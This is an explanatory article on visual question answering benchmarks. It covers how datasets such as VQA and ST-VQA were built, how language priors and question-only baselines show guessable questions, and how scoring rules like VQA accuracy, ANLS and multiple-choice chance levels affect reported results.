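# Visual Question Answering Benchmarks and What They Test

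## What is a visual question answering benchmark?

Visual question answering (VQA) is a task in which a system answers an ordinary-language question about an image. The image might show a pizza and the question might be "How many slices of pizza are there?" That is a sample question from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced what became the most widely used of the early datasets. In medicine, the image might be a chest X-ray and the question "Is the heart enlarged?" Clinical trainees wrote that question for the radiology dataset described in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018).

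A VQA benchmark is a fixed set of pictures and questions about them, together with reference answers and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers run a system on it and compare its score with those of other systems. A system can get many questions right from their wording alone, and since 2015 researchers have argued over how strongly a high score indicates that the system used the picture.

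*Visual question answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides questions into closed-ended ones, which have a fixed set of answers such as yes and no or a list of options, and open-ended ones, which the system answers in its own words. In its examples, which are about a still from *The Simpsons*, "Does Homer wear a hat?" is closed-ended, while "How is the man on the right feeling?" is open-ended, as are questions about colours, counts, positions and actions. The difference affects how to interpret a score, because random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right but almost no open-ended ones.

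### Why researchers proposed the task

In the mid-2010s, much of the work on images and language was on captioning, where a system writes a sentence describing a picture. Agrawal and colleagues thought captioning was too easy in some ways and that captions were too hard to grade. A system could produce a reasonable caption from a coarse impression of the scene and statistics on which words tend to follow which. For example, "A group of people on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. A question can be about a specific detail, such as what kind of cheese is on the pizza or what the moustache in the picture is made of. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) made the same point independently in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*.

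Answers to questions about pictures are easier to mark than captions. Two good captions of one picture may share hardly a word, and the automatic scores of the time agreed poorly with human judgement. Answers are usually one to three words long, so a program can compare them with what people answered. Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, added that a system has to answer a question to the point, whereas in an ordinary Turing test it can cheat by giving a vague reply that the human judge may read meaning into. They also noticed that the wording of a question can narrow the options before anyone looks at the picture, as in "Which object on the table is used for cutting?" They took this as a reason to give systems common sense, and do not seem to have worried that it was a flaw in the test.

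A few smaller benchmarks appeared before or alongside the large datasets. *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) introduced DAQUAR, which has 12,468 question-answer pairs written by people about 1,449 indoor images. *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that asks a system a series of yes/no questions about a street scene, while a human operator rejects ambiguous ones. The program picks questions whose answers are hard to predict from the previous answers, which protects against guessing. The large datasets lack this protection because people wrote whatever questions came to mind.

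*Visual Question Answering* (2016), an early survey, held that if an algorithm could answer arbitrary questions about images as well as people do, arguably much of computer vision would be solved. That claim depends on the questions being arbitrary, but a benchmark contains only a finite sample of questions, written by particular people or generated by a particular program, and the sample has its own patterns.

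### What a benchmark consists of

The images usually come from an existing collection. Agrawal and colleagues used COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs that each show several objects. Lau and colleagues used MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases.

People or programs write the questions. Paid online workers wrote those in the VQA dataset. For COCO-QA, a 2015 dataset, Ren and colleagues wrote a program that turns captions into questions. It turns "A man is riding a horse" into "What is the man riding?" and uses the word it removed, "horse", as the reference answer. When people supply the answers, they disagree, and one person's "white" is another's "tan" or "off-white". The VQA dataset therefore includes ten people's answers to each question, and its scoring rule, VQA accuracy, gives full credit to any answer that at least three of them gave.

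Designers then divide the material into splits. Developers fit a system on the training split, adjust it on the validation split and report its score on the test split, whose answers the organisers often keep private. The VQA organisers divided the test split for photographs into four parts. The first is for debugging and allows unlimited submissions. The second supplies the scores for papers and the public leaderboard, and the third decides the annual contest. The organisers never publish results on the fourth. If a system does much better on the second part than on the fourth, they suspect that its developers have tuned it to the test.

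All this guards against a system that has memorised particular items, but not against one that relies on patterns the training and test splits share. If "two" is the most common answer to "how many" questions in one split, it will normally be the most common in the other as well, so a system that has learned to favour it will score better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Visual Question Answering*, call testing on such similar splits the in-distribution setting. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen statistical respect, such as how often each answer occurs.

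The last part of a benchmark is a baseline, a simple method whose score shows how well a system can do without sophisticated techniques. The simplest baseline for the VQA dataset answers "yes" to everything. A slightly better one groups questions by their opening words and gives the most common training answer for each group. Another finds the most similar questions and images in the training split and copies their most common answer. Human performance serves as the upper reference point. A score of 55 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it is a much larger improvement over a baseline of 20 than over one of 50.

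### Classifiers and models that write

Scores in the VQA literature belong to two kinds of system. From 2015 to about 2020 nearly all of them were classifiers. A classifier has a fixed list of possible answers, assigns each a probability, and returns the most probable one. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey, gives the rule as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \; p(a \mid v, q; \theta)$$

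where $v$ is the image, $q$ the question, $\mathbb{A}$ the list of answers, and $\theta$ the parameters that the system acquired in training.

The main system in the 2015 VQA paper shows how this works. A network already trained to recognise objects turned the photograph into a row of 4,096 numbers. A second network took in the question word by word and turned it into another row. The system converted both rows to a length of 1,024 and multiplied them position by position. A final network used the product to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset. Those 1,000 made up 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation splits, so the system could not produce about one in six answers in those splits. Some later classifiers had longer lists. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) compared two models with 1,000 answers and the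 winner of the 2016 VQA contest, which had 3,000.

Such a list works poorly for other kinds of images. When Lau and colleagues gave their radiology questions to a classifier trained on everyday photographs, it answered many of the open-ended ones with "face", "clock" or "banana".

Today's systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small connecting module converts these into the form in which a large language model receives words. The language model processes the picture and the question together and produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one:

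$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \; p(y \mid v, q, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1}; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the whole vocabulary of tokens, and each new token depends on those already written. (Many systems draw the next token at random according to these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.) The answer does not have to come from a fixed list, but a long free-text answer is much harder to score than a single word.

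Classifiers and VLMs also base their guesses on different sources. A classifier learns which answers are common mostly from the benchmark's own training split. A VLM contains a language model trained on far more text than any VQA dataset holds, and it can answer the questions without having trained on the benchmark. Any guesses it makes come largely from what it has learned about the world.

### The colour of a banana

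Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a system can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" without looking at the image. The marking rule applies only to the answer, so this system gets the same score as one that examined the banana. A year later, Goyal and colleagues showed online workers a question with 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the answer would be different. They cite the banana question as a case where workers typically found none.

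Such a guess relies on a **language prior**, the tendency of certain question wordings to go with certain answers. In the notation above, the prior is $p(a \mid q)$, the probability of an answer given the question alone, whereas the task calls for $p(a \mid v, q)$. Some priors reflect the world, as with bananas, and others reflect the dataset. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answer "2" to "how many" questions whatever the object, "white" to "what color is" and "yes" to "is the". Since things do not generally come in twos, the preference for "2" comes from what people photograph and choose to ask about.

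With VLMs, the first sort of prior causes more trouble, and researchers now make pictures that contradict it. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced a set of such images, made by asking a VLM what colour an object has, picking one of the five least likely colours at random, and recolouring the object, while avoiding swaps that are hard to see, such as red for orange. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures, including a blue strawberry, and asks both what colour the object in the picture is and what colour such an object usually is. For the strawberry, the right answer to the first question is "blue" and to the second "red", so relying on prior knowledge is an error only when the question is about the object in the picture.

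**Grounding** means basing an answer on the relevant content of the image. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues speak of answering for the "right reasons": a grounded model should recognise a black object as black even if "white" was the usual answer to colour questions in training. A grounded answer can still be wrong, as when a system misjudges a yellow banana in poor light and answers "green". A system that answers "yellow" only because that is the usual answer for bananas is correct without grounding. Grounding can also be partial. A system might use the image to recognise a kitchen, but then call the fridge white because most fridges are, without using the part of the image that shows the fridge.

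A **shortcut** is any regularity in a dataset that gives the right answer without the skill being tested. Language priors are the best-known kind in VQA, but multiple-choice options can also create shortcuts. If "yes" and "no" appeared among the options only for yes/no questions, the options alone would reveal the question type. To prevent this, the 2015 dataset includes the ten most popular answers, "yes" and "no" among them, in the options for every multiple-choice question. Some of its distractors, the wrong options, came from people who had answered without seeing the picture, so that the options would include tempting guesses. A model can also take a shortcut by predicting an answer from the picture while ignoring the question, although Ma and colleagues report that this is less common.

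The standard way to detect language priors is with a **question-only baseline**, a model trained and tested on the questions without the images. Ren and colleagues called theirs "blind" models, and also had a "deaf" one, which received the image and only the question type. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) describes a version of its system that ignores the image, built to find out how much information the questions already contain. Goyal and colleagues treat the performance gap between a full system and its question-only version as a measure of how successfully the system uses the image.

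That reading is reasonable for the field as a whole but less precise than it sounds for a single system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question-only baseline scores 50 and the full system scores 60. The full system may have guessed its way to 50 and used the picture for the other 10, or it may have examined the picture every time and earned 50 of its points on questions that were guessable anyway. Subtracting one score from the other can't distinguish these cases. The baseline does show that a system can score 50 without receiving an image, so a score has to be well above that to be evidence that a system uses the image. Even this depends on the quality of the baseline, since a poor question-only model understates how much the wording reveals.

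Researchers usually measure a VLM's image-removed accuracy by testing the finished model without the picture, rather than by training a separate model. In *HumanVQA* (2026), for example, each model answered the same 960 items a second time without the pictures. Models that accept text alone received only the question and the options, and those that require an image received a uniform grey rectangle of the original size. Besides subtracting this accuracy from the accuracy with pictures, *HumanVQA* repeated the main analysis for each model on only the items it had missed without the picture.

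## What does the original VQA dataset ask, and how much can be answered without the picture?

Agrawal and colleagues built the VQA dataset on 204,721 COCO photographs. For each photograph, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote one question each, for a total of 614,163. The researchers wanted harder questions than "What color is the cat?", which basic computer vision might answer, so they ran pilot studies asking workers for questions that would stump a toddler, an alien or a smart robot. The robot prompt drew the most interesting and varied questions, so they used it for the dataset.

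The final instructions described a robot that could already name and locate the objects in a scene and recognise their colours and textures, as well as people's poses and expressions. Workers had to "stump" it with a question that any human looking at the picture could easily answer. They also saw the earlier questions about the same picture, with a note that the robot knew those answers. Each question had to require the picture, and could not be a generic one that would suit many other scenes. The designers thus anticipated the problem of guessable questions and tried to prevent it through the instructions.

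Ten other workers then answered each question while looking at the picture. They were instructed to write a brief phrase, leave out their opinions, and answer as most other people would. Three workers also answered each question without the picture, which let the designers measure how well people could answer using common sense alone. The thirteen answers per question add up to almost eight million for the photographs.

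The dataset has a second part, with 150,000 questions about 50,000 clip-art scenes. Workers made the scenes by dragging items onto a background, choosing from 20 jointed paper dolls with eight facial expressions, 31 animals and over a hundred objects. Software was still unreliable at recognising things in photographs in 2015, and the clip art let researchers study reasoning about a scene without solving that problem first. People asked much the same kinds of question about the clip-art scenes as about the photographs.

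### The mix of questions and answers

Most questions are four to ten words long. The most common openings are "What is" (13.8% of questions), "How many" (10.3%), "Is the" (10.2%) and "What color" (9.0%), while only 1.2% begin with "Why". About 38% of the questions about photographs are yes/no questions, and 59% of their answers are "yes". Another 12% have a number as the answer, and 26% of those answers are "2", the most common number. The remaining half have other kinds of answers. Nearly nine in ten answers in the whole dataset are a single word.

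For 10,000 of the questions, Agrawal and colleagues also asked workers how old a person would have to be to answer. The workers judged that children of eight or under could answer 55% of them ("Is that a bird in the sky?") and that 5.5% required an adult ("Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?"). The designers acknowledge that these ages are only the workers' impressions, and nobody tested any children.

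The mix of question types matters because the overall score is an average over all questions. Kafle and Kanan calculated in their 2016 survey *Visual Question Answering* that a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "Is" and "Are" raises the overall score by 5%, while the same improvement on "Why" and "Where" questions raises it by only 0.6%. They suggested scoring each question type separately and averaging the results, so that the easy, frequent types would not dominate the score.

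### People who could not see the picture

Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the pictures matter by scoring people's answers under three conditions: with the question alone, with the question and someone else's caption for the picture, and with the question and the picture itself.

| What people received | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Photographs** | | | | |
| Question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
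| Question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
| Question and picture | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |
| **Clip-art scenes** | | | | |
| Question only | 43.27 | 66.65 | 28.52 | 23.66 |
| Question and caption | 54.34 | 74.70 | 41.19 | 40.18 |
| Question and picture | 87.49 | 95.96 | 95.04 | 75.33 |

(Scores are VQA accuracy in percent. The caption rows come from a smaller sample of 3,000 questions.)

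People answering questions about photographs scored 42 points higher when they could see the picture than when they had only the question, and 26 points higher than when they had the question and a caption. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that common sense alone is not enough and that visual information is critical to the task.

That is plainly right for people, but 40.8% is a poor estimate of how well the questions can be answered from their wording alone. The workers without the picture were told that they could not answer correctly and should give a "plausible" answer, one that somebody else who couldn't see the scene would accept as possibly true. That is a different task from guessing the most likely answer. For most "how many" questions, "4" is as plausible as "2", but "2" is right far more often. A program that answers "yes" to everything scored 70.8% on the yes/no questions, three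 points higher than these workers. A program that gives the most common answer for the question's opening words scored 35.8% on the number questions, ten points higher than the workers.

Unlike a trained model, the people also didn't know how often each answer occurs in the dataset. The same thing had happened on DAQUAR, a smaller dataset of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, people guessing without the images got between 7% and 8% of answers right, while the question-only model got 17.15%. Adding the image raised the model's score only to 19.43%, while people who could see the images got 50.2%.

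### Why people who can see it agree on only 83%

The human score of 83.3% measures agreement with other people, so it doesn't mean that people misperceive one photograph in six. Scoring compares strings of letters, so "happy" doesn't match "joyful", and the ten workers gave an average of 2.7 different answers to each question about a photograph. Gurari and Grauman (2016) found in *Visual Question* that all ten gave the same answer to 54% of the yes/no questions, 35% of the number questions and 22% of the others. In the clip-art scenes, which contain few objects, they were unanimous on 65% of the number questions, so some of the disagreement over photographs probably comes from counting objects in crowded scenes.

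Many questions have no single right answer. Gurari and Grauman give an example in which ten people explained why a woman's head is blurry in a photograph, with answers that included "photoshop", "ghost", "movement" and "underage". Kafle and Kanan give the example "Would you like to fly in that?", on which workers split four to six. They also found that in over 59% of "Why" questions, fewer than three people gave exactly the same answer, so no answer to those questions can get full marks. Some workers also made mistakes, such as the half who replied "yes" when asked why they would call a woman strong.

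Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, had workers label the reasons answers differed on about 45,000 questions. A third of the questions came from the second version of the VQA dataset and the rest from blind people asking about their own photographs. At least two of five labellers chose ambiguity as a reason for 81% of the questions, answers at different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") for 73%, and synonyms for 68%. Most questions had several reasons. Careless or spam answers accounted for only about 1%. About 12% of the VQA questions were difficult, meaning they needed expertise or a lot of effort.

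Multiple choice removes much of the variation in wording, which raises human scores. On a random 3,000 questions about photographs, people averaged 88.5% when choosing from the 18 options and 80.6% when writing their own answers. Nearly all of the gain came from questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, where the score rose from 69.7% to 84.6%. Seeing the options may also help people choose, so wording may not explain the whole gain. A machine's distance from 83.3% is therefore a fairer measure of its shortcomings than its distance from 100%.

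### What machines scored without the picture

Agrawal and colleagues tested several baselines on the open-ended questions about photographs. The last row of the table is the classifier from the previous section, and the row above it is the same classifier without the image. (LSTM, for long short-term memory, is the type of network that processes the question.)

| System | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
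|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Commonest answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Answer copied from similar training examples | 42.70 | 71.89 | 24.36 | 21.94 |
| Picture only | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Question only (LSTM) | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Question and picture | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

Always answering "yes" scores 71% on yes/no questions, although only 59% of their answers are "yes", because VQA accuracy also gives credit for minority answers.

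The question-only network scored about 50%, almost ten points higher than people who answered without the picture. Adding the image raised the score by 7.4 points to 57.75%, closing less than a quarter of the gap between the question-only network and human performance. In the original conference paper, Agrawal and colleagues reported a lower best score of 53.74%, which was five points above the corresponding question-only network.

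Adding the photograph raised accuracy by 2.1 points on yes/no questions, 2.1 on number questions and 13.1 on all others. These other questions make up about half of the dataset, so they account for more than six of the seven points gained overall. On number questions, the full system, with its trained networks for image and text, scored one point higher than always giving the most common answer for each question type.

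Agrawal and colleagues also broke down the results of a simpler system by how the question begins. This system represents a question by the words in it.

| Question begins | Share of questions | Question only | With picture | People with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sport | 0.8% | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |
| What animal | 0.5% | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |
| What color | 9.0% | 33.37 | 43.53 | 86.06 |
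| Is there | 3.6% | 86.50 | 86.37 | 96.43 |
| Is the | 10.2% | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
| How many | 10.3% | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |
| Why | 1.2% | 16.24 | 13.94 | 21.50 |

Adding the picture more than doubled the system's score on questions about sports and animals, which together make up just over 1% of the dataset. On "How many" and "Is the" questions, which together make up a fifth of the dataset, the system did slightly worse with the picture than without it.

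One explanation is that the systems' image input was too crude. They received a single row of numbers summarising the whole photograph, which can help tell a tennis court from a ski slope but is poor for counting chairs. The results offer some support for this: a version of the simpler system that received human-written captions in place of the image scored 54.7%, against 52.6% with the image, though on a different split. On this view, the questions do require the picture, but the programs of 2015 couldn't make use of it.

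The clip-art scenes make it possible to test whether poor image recognition explains the small gain from adding the picture, because the objects in each scene and their positions are known exactly. *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) gave a network this information and tested it on the yes/no questions. Always answering "yes" scored 68.7%, a question-only network scored 78.9%, and the network with the near-perfect scene description scored 79.2%, a gain of 0.3 points. The same network did benefit from the description when it was trained on scenes where the question alone was less predictive of the answer, so the features were usable. At least for yes/no questions, then, crude image recognition is not the main reason for the small gain. Using the picture did little to improve the network's answers on the original training data, so it had little effect on what the network learned.

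Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested how much a model's answers depend on the image. They took 263 questions that workers had asked about at least 25 different images and checked how often the 2015 model's answer changed between images. For 56% of the questions, it gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The figure was 40% for the winner of the 2016 contest, which weights different regions of the image according to the question. They also cut questions short and found that, for 40% of them, the 2015 model had settled on its final answer after half of the words. Repeating an answer did little to lower this model's accuracy. On questions where it gave the same answer for just over half of the images, it scored 56%, slightly above its overall 54%. They note that this behaviour is in a sense "correct", because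 training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of the data.

### Where the language priors come from

Some of the regularities reflect facts about the world. The question "What color are the trees?" occurs 73 times in the training and validation data, and Kafle and Kanan report that the majority answer is "green" for 70 of them. Other regularities come from the choice of photographs. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", evidently because COCO has many photographs of tennis. The answer "2" is right for 39% of questions beginning "How many", and its lead is also due to the dataset.

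The wording of a question can also give away its answer in less obvious ways. Kafle and Kanan tested the model that won the 2016 contest on photographs of seven common sports, phrasing the question three ways. It scored 33.6% on "What are they doing?", 78% on "What are they playing?" and 86.4% on "What sport are they playing?", though the images and correct answers were the same each time. People tend to include helpful words like "playing" when they write questions, and a model trained on those questions comes to depend on those words.

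The rest comes from the way the questions were collected. Workers looked at the picture while they wrote, and people mostly ask whether there is a clock tower when they can see one. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias and credit Zhang and colleagues with the observation. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. On questions that begin "Do you see a...", a program that always answers "yes" has a VQA accuracy of 87%.

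In the notation of the previous section, the language prior is an average over the pictures that a question might be about:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{v} p(a \mid v, q)\; p(v \mid q)$$

Workers looked at the picture when they wrote a question, so the question itself is evidence about the picture. If they had not looked, $p(v \mid q)$ would be the same for every picture and the prior would reflect how common clock towers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 photographs show a clock tower, that workers ask about it for ten of those, and that one worker asks about a clock tower in a photograph without one. Only 1% of the photographs have a clock tower, but "yes" is right for ten of the eleven questions. The instruction that a question must need the picture does not prevent this, because being sure of the answer to any of the eleven still requires the picture.

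The effect can also favour "no". In the clip-art scenes, Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions beginning "Are there leaves on", for which always answering "no" scores 98%. Many scenes have leafy trees, but people don't think to ask about the leaves unless they are missing. Likewise, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh report that workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when the ground was covered with snow. Some clip-art priors simply reflect gaps in the clip-art library, which contains no rain or open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" is always "no".

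To remove the priming, Kafle and Kanan used COCO's object labels to determine which photographs contain a person, then asked whether there were any people in the picture. Their 115,542 questions had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The 2016 contest winner, which scored 83% on the VQA dataset's yes/no questions, got 47% of these right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Kafle and Kanan thought the likely cause was severe bias in its training data rather than an inability of the network to learn the task.

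## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

Always answering "yes" scores well on the VQA dataset partly because of the marking rule. Marking rules differ in how much credit they give a guess and how much they deduct from a correct answer with unexpected wording.

### VQA accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues score an open-ended answer $a$ by the number of people, out of ten, who gave it:

$$\text{acc}(a) = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave } a}{3},\ 1\right)$$

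Before comparing answers, the scoring program standardises the system's answer and the human answers. According to the VQA organisers' *Results Format Overview*, the program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't"). It also removes full stops, except in decimals, and replaces most other punctuation with spaces. It keeps apostrophes, so that "girl's" doesn't become "girls", and colons, which appear in times such as 2:50.

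After that, the match has to be exact, so "dog" and "dogs" are different answers. Agrawal and colleagues decided against scoring by similarity of meaning because the available methods often grouped words that the test has to distinguish, such as "left" and "right". WUPS, which Malinowski and Fritz had introduced with DAQUAR, does score by similarity of meaning, based on how close two words are in a tree of concepts. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) note in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* that "raven" and "writing desk" get a WUPS score of 0.4.

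The official scores come from a slightly different calculation. A person's answer can only be compared with those of the other nine people, so a machine compared with all ten would have an advantage. The program therefore leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. If $k$ people gave the answer, then $k$ of the ten sets are missing one of them, and the score is

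$$\frac{k \cdot \min\left(\frac{k-1}{3}, 1\right) + (10-k)\cdot \min\left(\frac{k}{3}, 1\right)}{10}$$

If two people gave an answer, only one of them remains in two of the ten sets, which gives 1/3, and both remain in the other eight, which gives 2/3. The average is 0.6. An answer from one person scores 0.3, an answer from three scores 0.9, and an answer from four or more scores 1. Full credit therefore takes four people, although most descriptions of the metric give the number as three.

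Jolly and colleagues object that the rule ignores which answer was most common. In one of their examples, a model gets full marks for "yes" when most people answered "no". If ten people split six to four on a yes/no question, both answers score 1. If they split seven to three, the minority answer still scores 0.9, and at eight to two it scores 0.6. A system that guesses therefore loses few points on questions people disagree about.

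Their remedy first divides the number of people who gave the answer by the number who gave the most common answer, so the most common answer always scores 1. This lowers the average only slightly, from 54.2% to 52.3% for the model they tested on the VQA dataset.

### Partial credit for misread text

Exact matching is a poor fit for questions about text in a picture, because a system may find the right sign but misread one letter. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) introduced average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) to score answers in ST-VQA, a dataset of such questions.

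The calculation starts from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The program divides this by the length of the longer string, as Dey, Valveny and Harit (2022) write out in *EKTVQA*, to get a normalized distance $NL$ between 0 and 1. The similarity of a reference answer $a$ and a system's answer $o$ is then

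$$s(a, o) = \begin{cases} 1 - NL(a,o) & \text{if } NL(a,o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } NL(a,o) \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Some questions have more than one reference answer. One ST-VQA question asks where a train is going, and the references are "To New York" and "New York". The answer "New York" has a similarity of 0.73 with the longer one and 1 with the shorter, and the program keeps the better result. The ANLS of a system is the mean over all $N$ questions:

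$$\text{ANLS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j s(a_{ij}, o_i)$$

The cut-off is there to separate two kinds of mistake. Biten and colleagues reason that if half of the answer is wrong, the system has probably picked the wrong piece of text, whereas a smaller error is probably a misreading. Three cases show how well this works:

| Reference | System's answer | Edits | Longer string | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
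| STARBUCKS | STARBUKS | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 1984 | 1934 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system makes a single-character error each time, and its ANLS over the three questions is 0.55. The metric was designed for errors like "STARBUKS", but "1934" also scores 0.75 despite being fifty years off. A system can even earn this credit without reading any text. If it answered "2015" to every question about a year, it would score at least 0.75 whenever the true year was between 2010 and 2019.

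Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, give a similar example from a set of questions about scanned documents. The reference answer is "up to 12 milligrams". The answer "up to 1z milligrams", with its unreadable number, scores 0.95, while the correct answer "up to 12 mgs" scores about 0.6. They propose requiring an exact match for numbers and adding a second score for whether the answer appears on the page and how close it is to the right place. When they re-marked the top ten entries on the leaderboard of DocVQA, the best-known benchmark of this kind, all but one model changed position.

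A common rule for scoring questions about charts, which *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) applies to the ChartQA benchmark, accepts any number within 5% of the reference answer. This is a problem for years. If the correct answer is 1984, "1934" would get full marks, because 5% of 1984 is 99. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps a tolerance for ordinary numbers but requires years to match exactly, and uses ANLS only for text.

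It is also unclear how to score an answer exactly at the cut-off. If the reference is "15" and the system answers "12", one of two characters is wrong, so the normalized distance is 0.5. The formula gives this answer 0, but Biten and colleagues also write that the score is 0 if the distance is "larger than" 0.5, which would give it 0.5. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) and the scoring script described in Hugging Face's *Metric Card for ANLS* keep a similarity of exactly 0.5, whereas *DocIntent* (2026) follows the original formula. Two-digit numbers with one wrong digit all fall on this boundary, so two papers could report different scores for the same answers.

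Partial credit can change which system wins. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a contest on ST-VQA, whose hardest task gave systems no list of possible answers. A system called VTA won that task with an ANLS of 0.282, ahead of QAQ with 0.256, but QAQ had more exact matches, with 19.2% of answers right against 18.1%. People don't get full marks on either measure. In *Multimodal grid features and cell pointers for Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Gómez, Biten and colleagues, 2020), people who answered 1,000 of the test questions reached an ANLS of 0.85 and an exact accuracy of 78%.

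### Multiple choice and chance

Multiple choice avoids most of these difficulties, since the system has to pick one of the given answers. Usually one option is right, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the system picked it. A VLM writes text, so a program first has to find the chosen option in its output. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* describes searching the text for the option's letter. A program that accepts only the letter will mark a model wrong if it gives the right answer in words without the letter.

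With $k$ options, random guessing gets $1/k$ of the questions right on average: 50% with two options, 25% with four and 20% with five. If a system knows the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores $s + (1-s)/k$. The same score can therefore stand for very different amounts of knowledge:

| Options | Chance level | Share known if the score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
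| 4 | 25% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |

Luck can change scores considerably on a small test. With 100 four-option questions, random guessing usually gives a score between 17% and 33%.

All this assumes that the guesser finds every option equally likely, which is rarely true. The VQA dataset's multiple-choice questions have 18 options each, so a random guess among them would be right less than 6% of the time. The options include the right answer, guesses from three people who hadn't seen the picture, the ten most popular answers ("yes", "no", "white", "red", "blue", "green" and the numbers from 1 to 4), and right answers to other, randomly chosen questions. If the question is "What is the dog chasing?", a system can rule out all ten popular answers from the wording alone, and probably most of the random ones too. That leaves the right answer and three plausible guesses, so the chance level is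 closer to 25%.

Distractors can also give away the answer. If a test's right answers are long and careful and its wrong ones are short and careless, a model can do well by picking the longest option, without using the question or the picture. Making distractors closer to the right answer helps, but if they are too close they are also right, as "sofa" would be if the listed answer were "couch". Accuracy with the image removed is a better reference point than chance because it includes whatever a model can get from the options.

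### Medical answers

Medical benchmarks commonly report separate scores for closed-ended and open-ended questions. The closed-ended score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. Most closed-ended questions are yes/no, so random guessing scores about 50%, and always answering "no" scores higher if "no" is the more common answer.

Open-ended questions usually have a single reference answer, such as "right lower lobe". Researchers tend to require an exact match when testing classifiers, but for VLMs many report recall, the share of the reference's words that appear anywhere in the model's answer. "There is an opacity in the left lower lobe" therefore scores 0.67, even though it places the problem in the wrong lung. A hedged answer such as "It could be the left or the right lower lobe" scores 1. Some benchmarks use BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts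 shared sequences of words. Agrawal and colleagues had rejected BLEU for questions about everyday photographs because most of the answers are single words, for which it amounts to exact matching. None of these methods gives credit for "cardiomegaly" when the reference is "enlarged heart", though the two mean the same.

A combined score for closed-ended and open-ended questions depends on the proportion of each. A system that gets 80% on closed-ended questions and 40% on open-ended ones averages 64% if three fifths of the questions are closed-ended, and 56% if two fifths are.

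### Correct answers that don't match

Classifiers learn from the training split how people phrase their answers, but a VLM can phrase a correct answer differently from the reference. If the reference is "blue" and the model writes "The car is blue.", normalization leaves "car is blue", which doesn't match and scores 0. ANLS also gives 0, because the sentence is four times as long as the reference and the similarity of 0.25 is below the cut-off.

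Exact matching mostly errs by marking correct answers wrong. For *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) had five people judge each of about 22,000 answers that VLMs and similar systems had given to questions from three datasets. In 16.3% of cases, at least four of the five called the answer correct, but its VQA accuracy was below 0.5. The opposite error, a high VQA accuracy for an answer that people rejected, occurred in only 1.7% of cases.

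Mañas and colleagues then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause, sometimes assigning more than one. In 34%, the question had several good answers (for example, a skier's sticks are for both "balance" and "pushing"). In 28%, the answer was more or less detailed or wordy than the references, and in 21% it was a synonym. In 18%, the question or answer was vague, such as "many" for the number of sheep. In 8%, they thought the people who accepted the answer were wrong.

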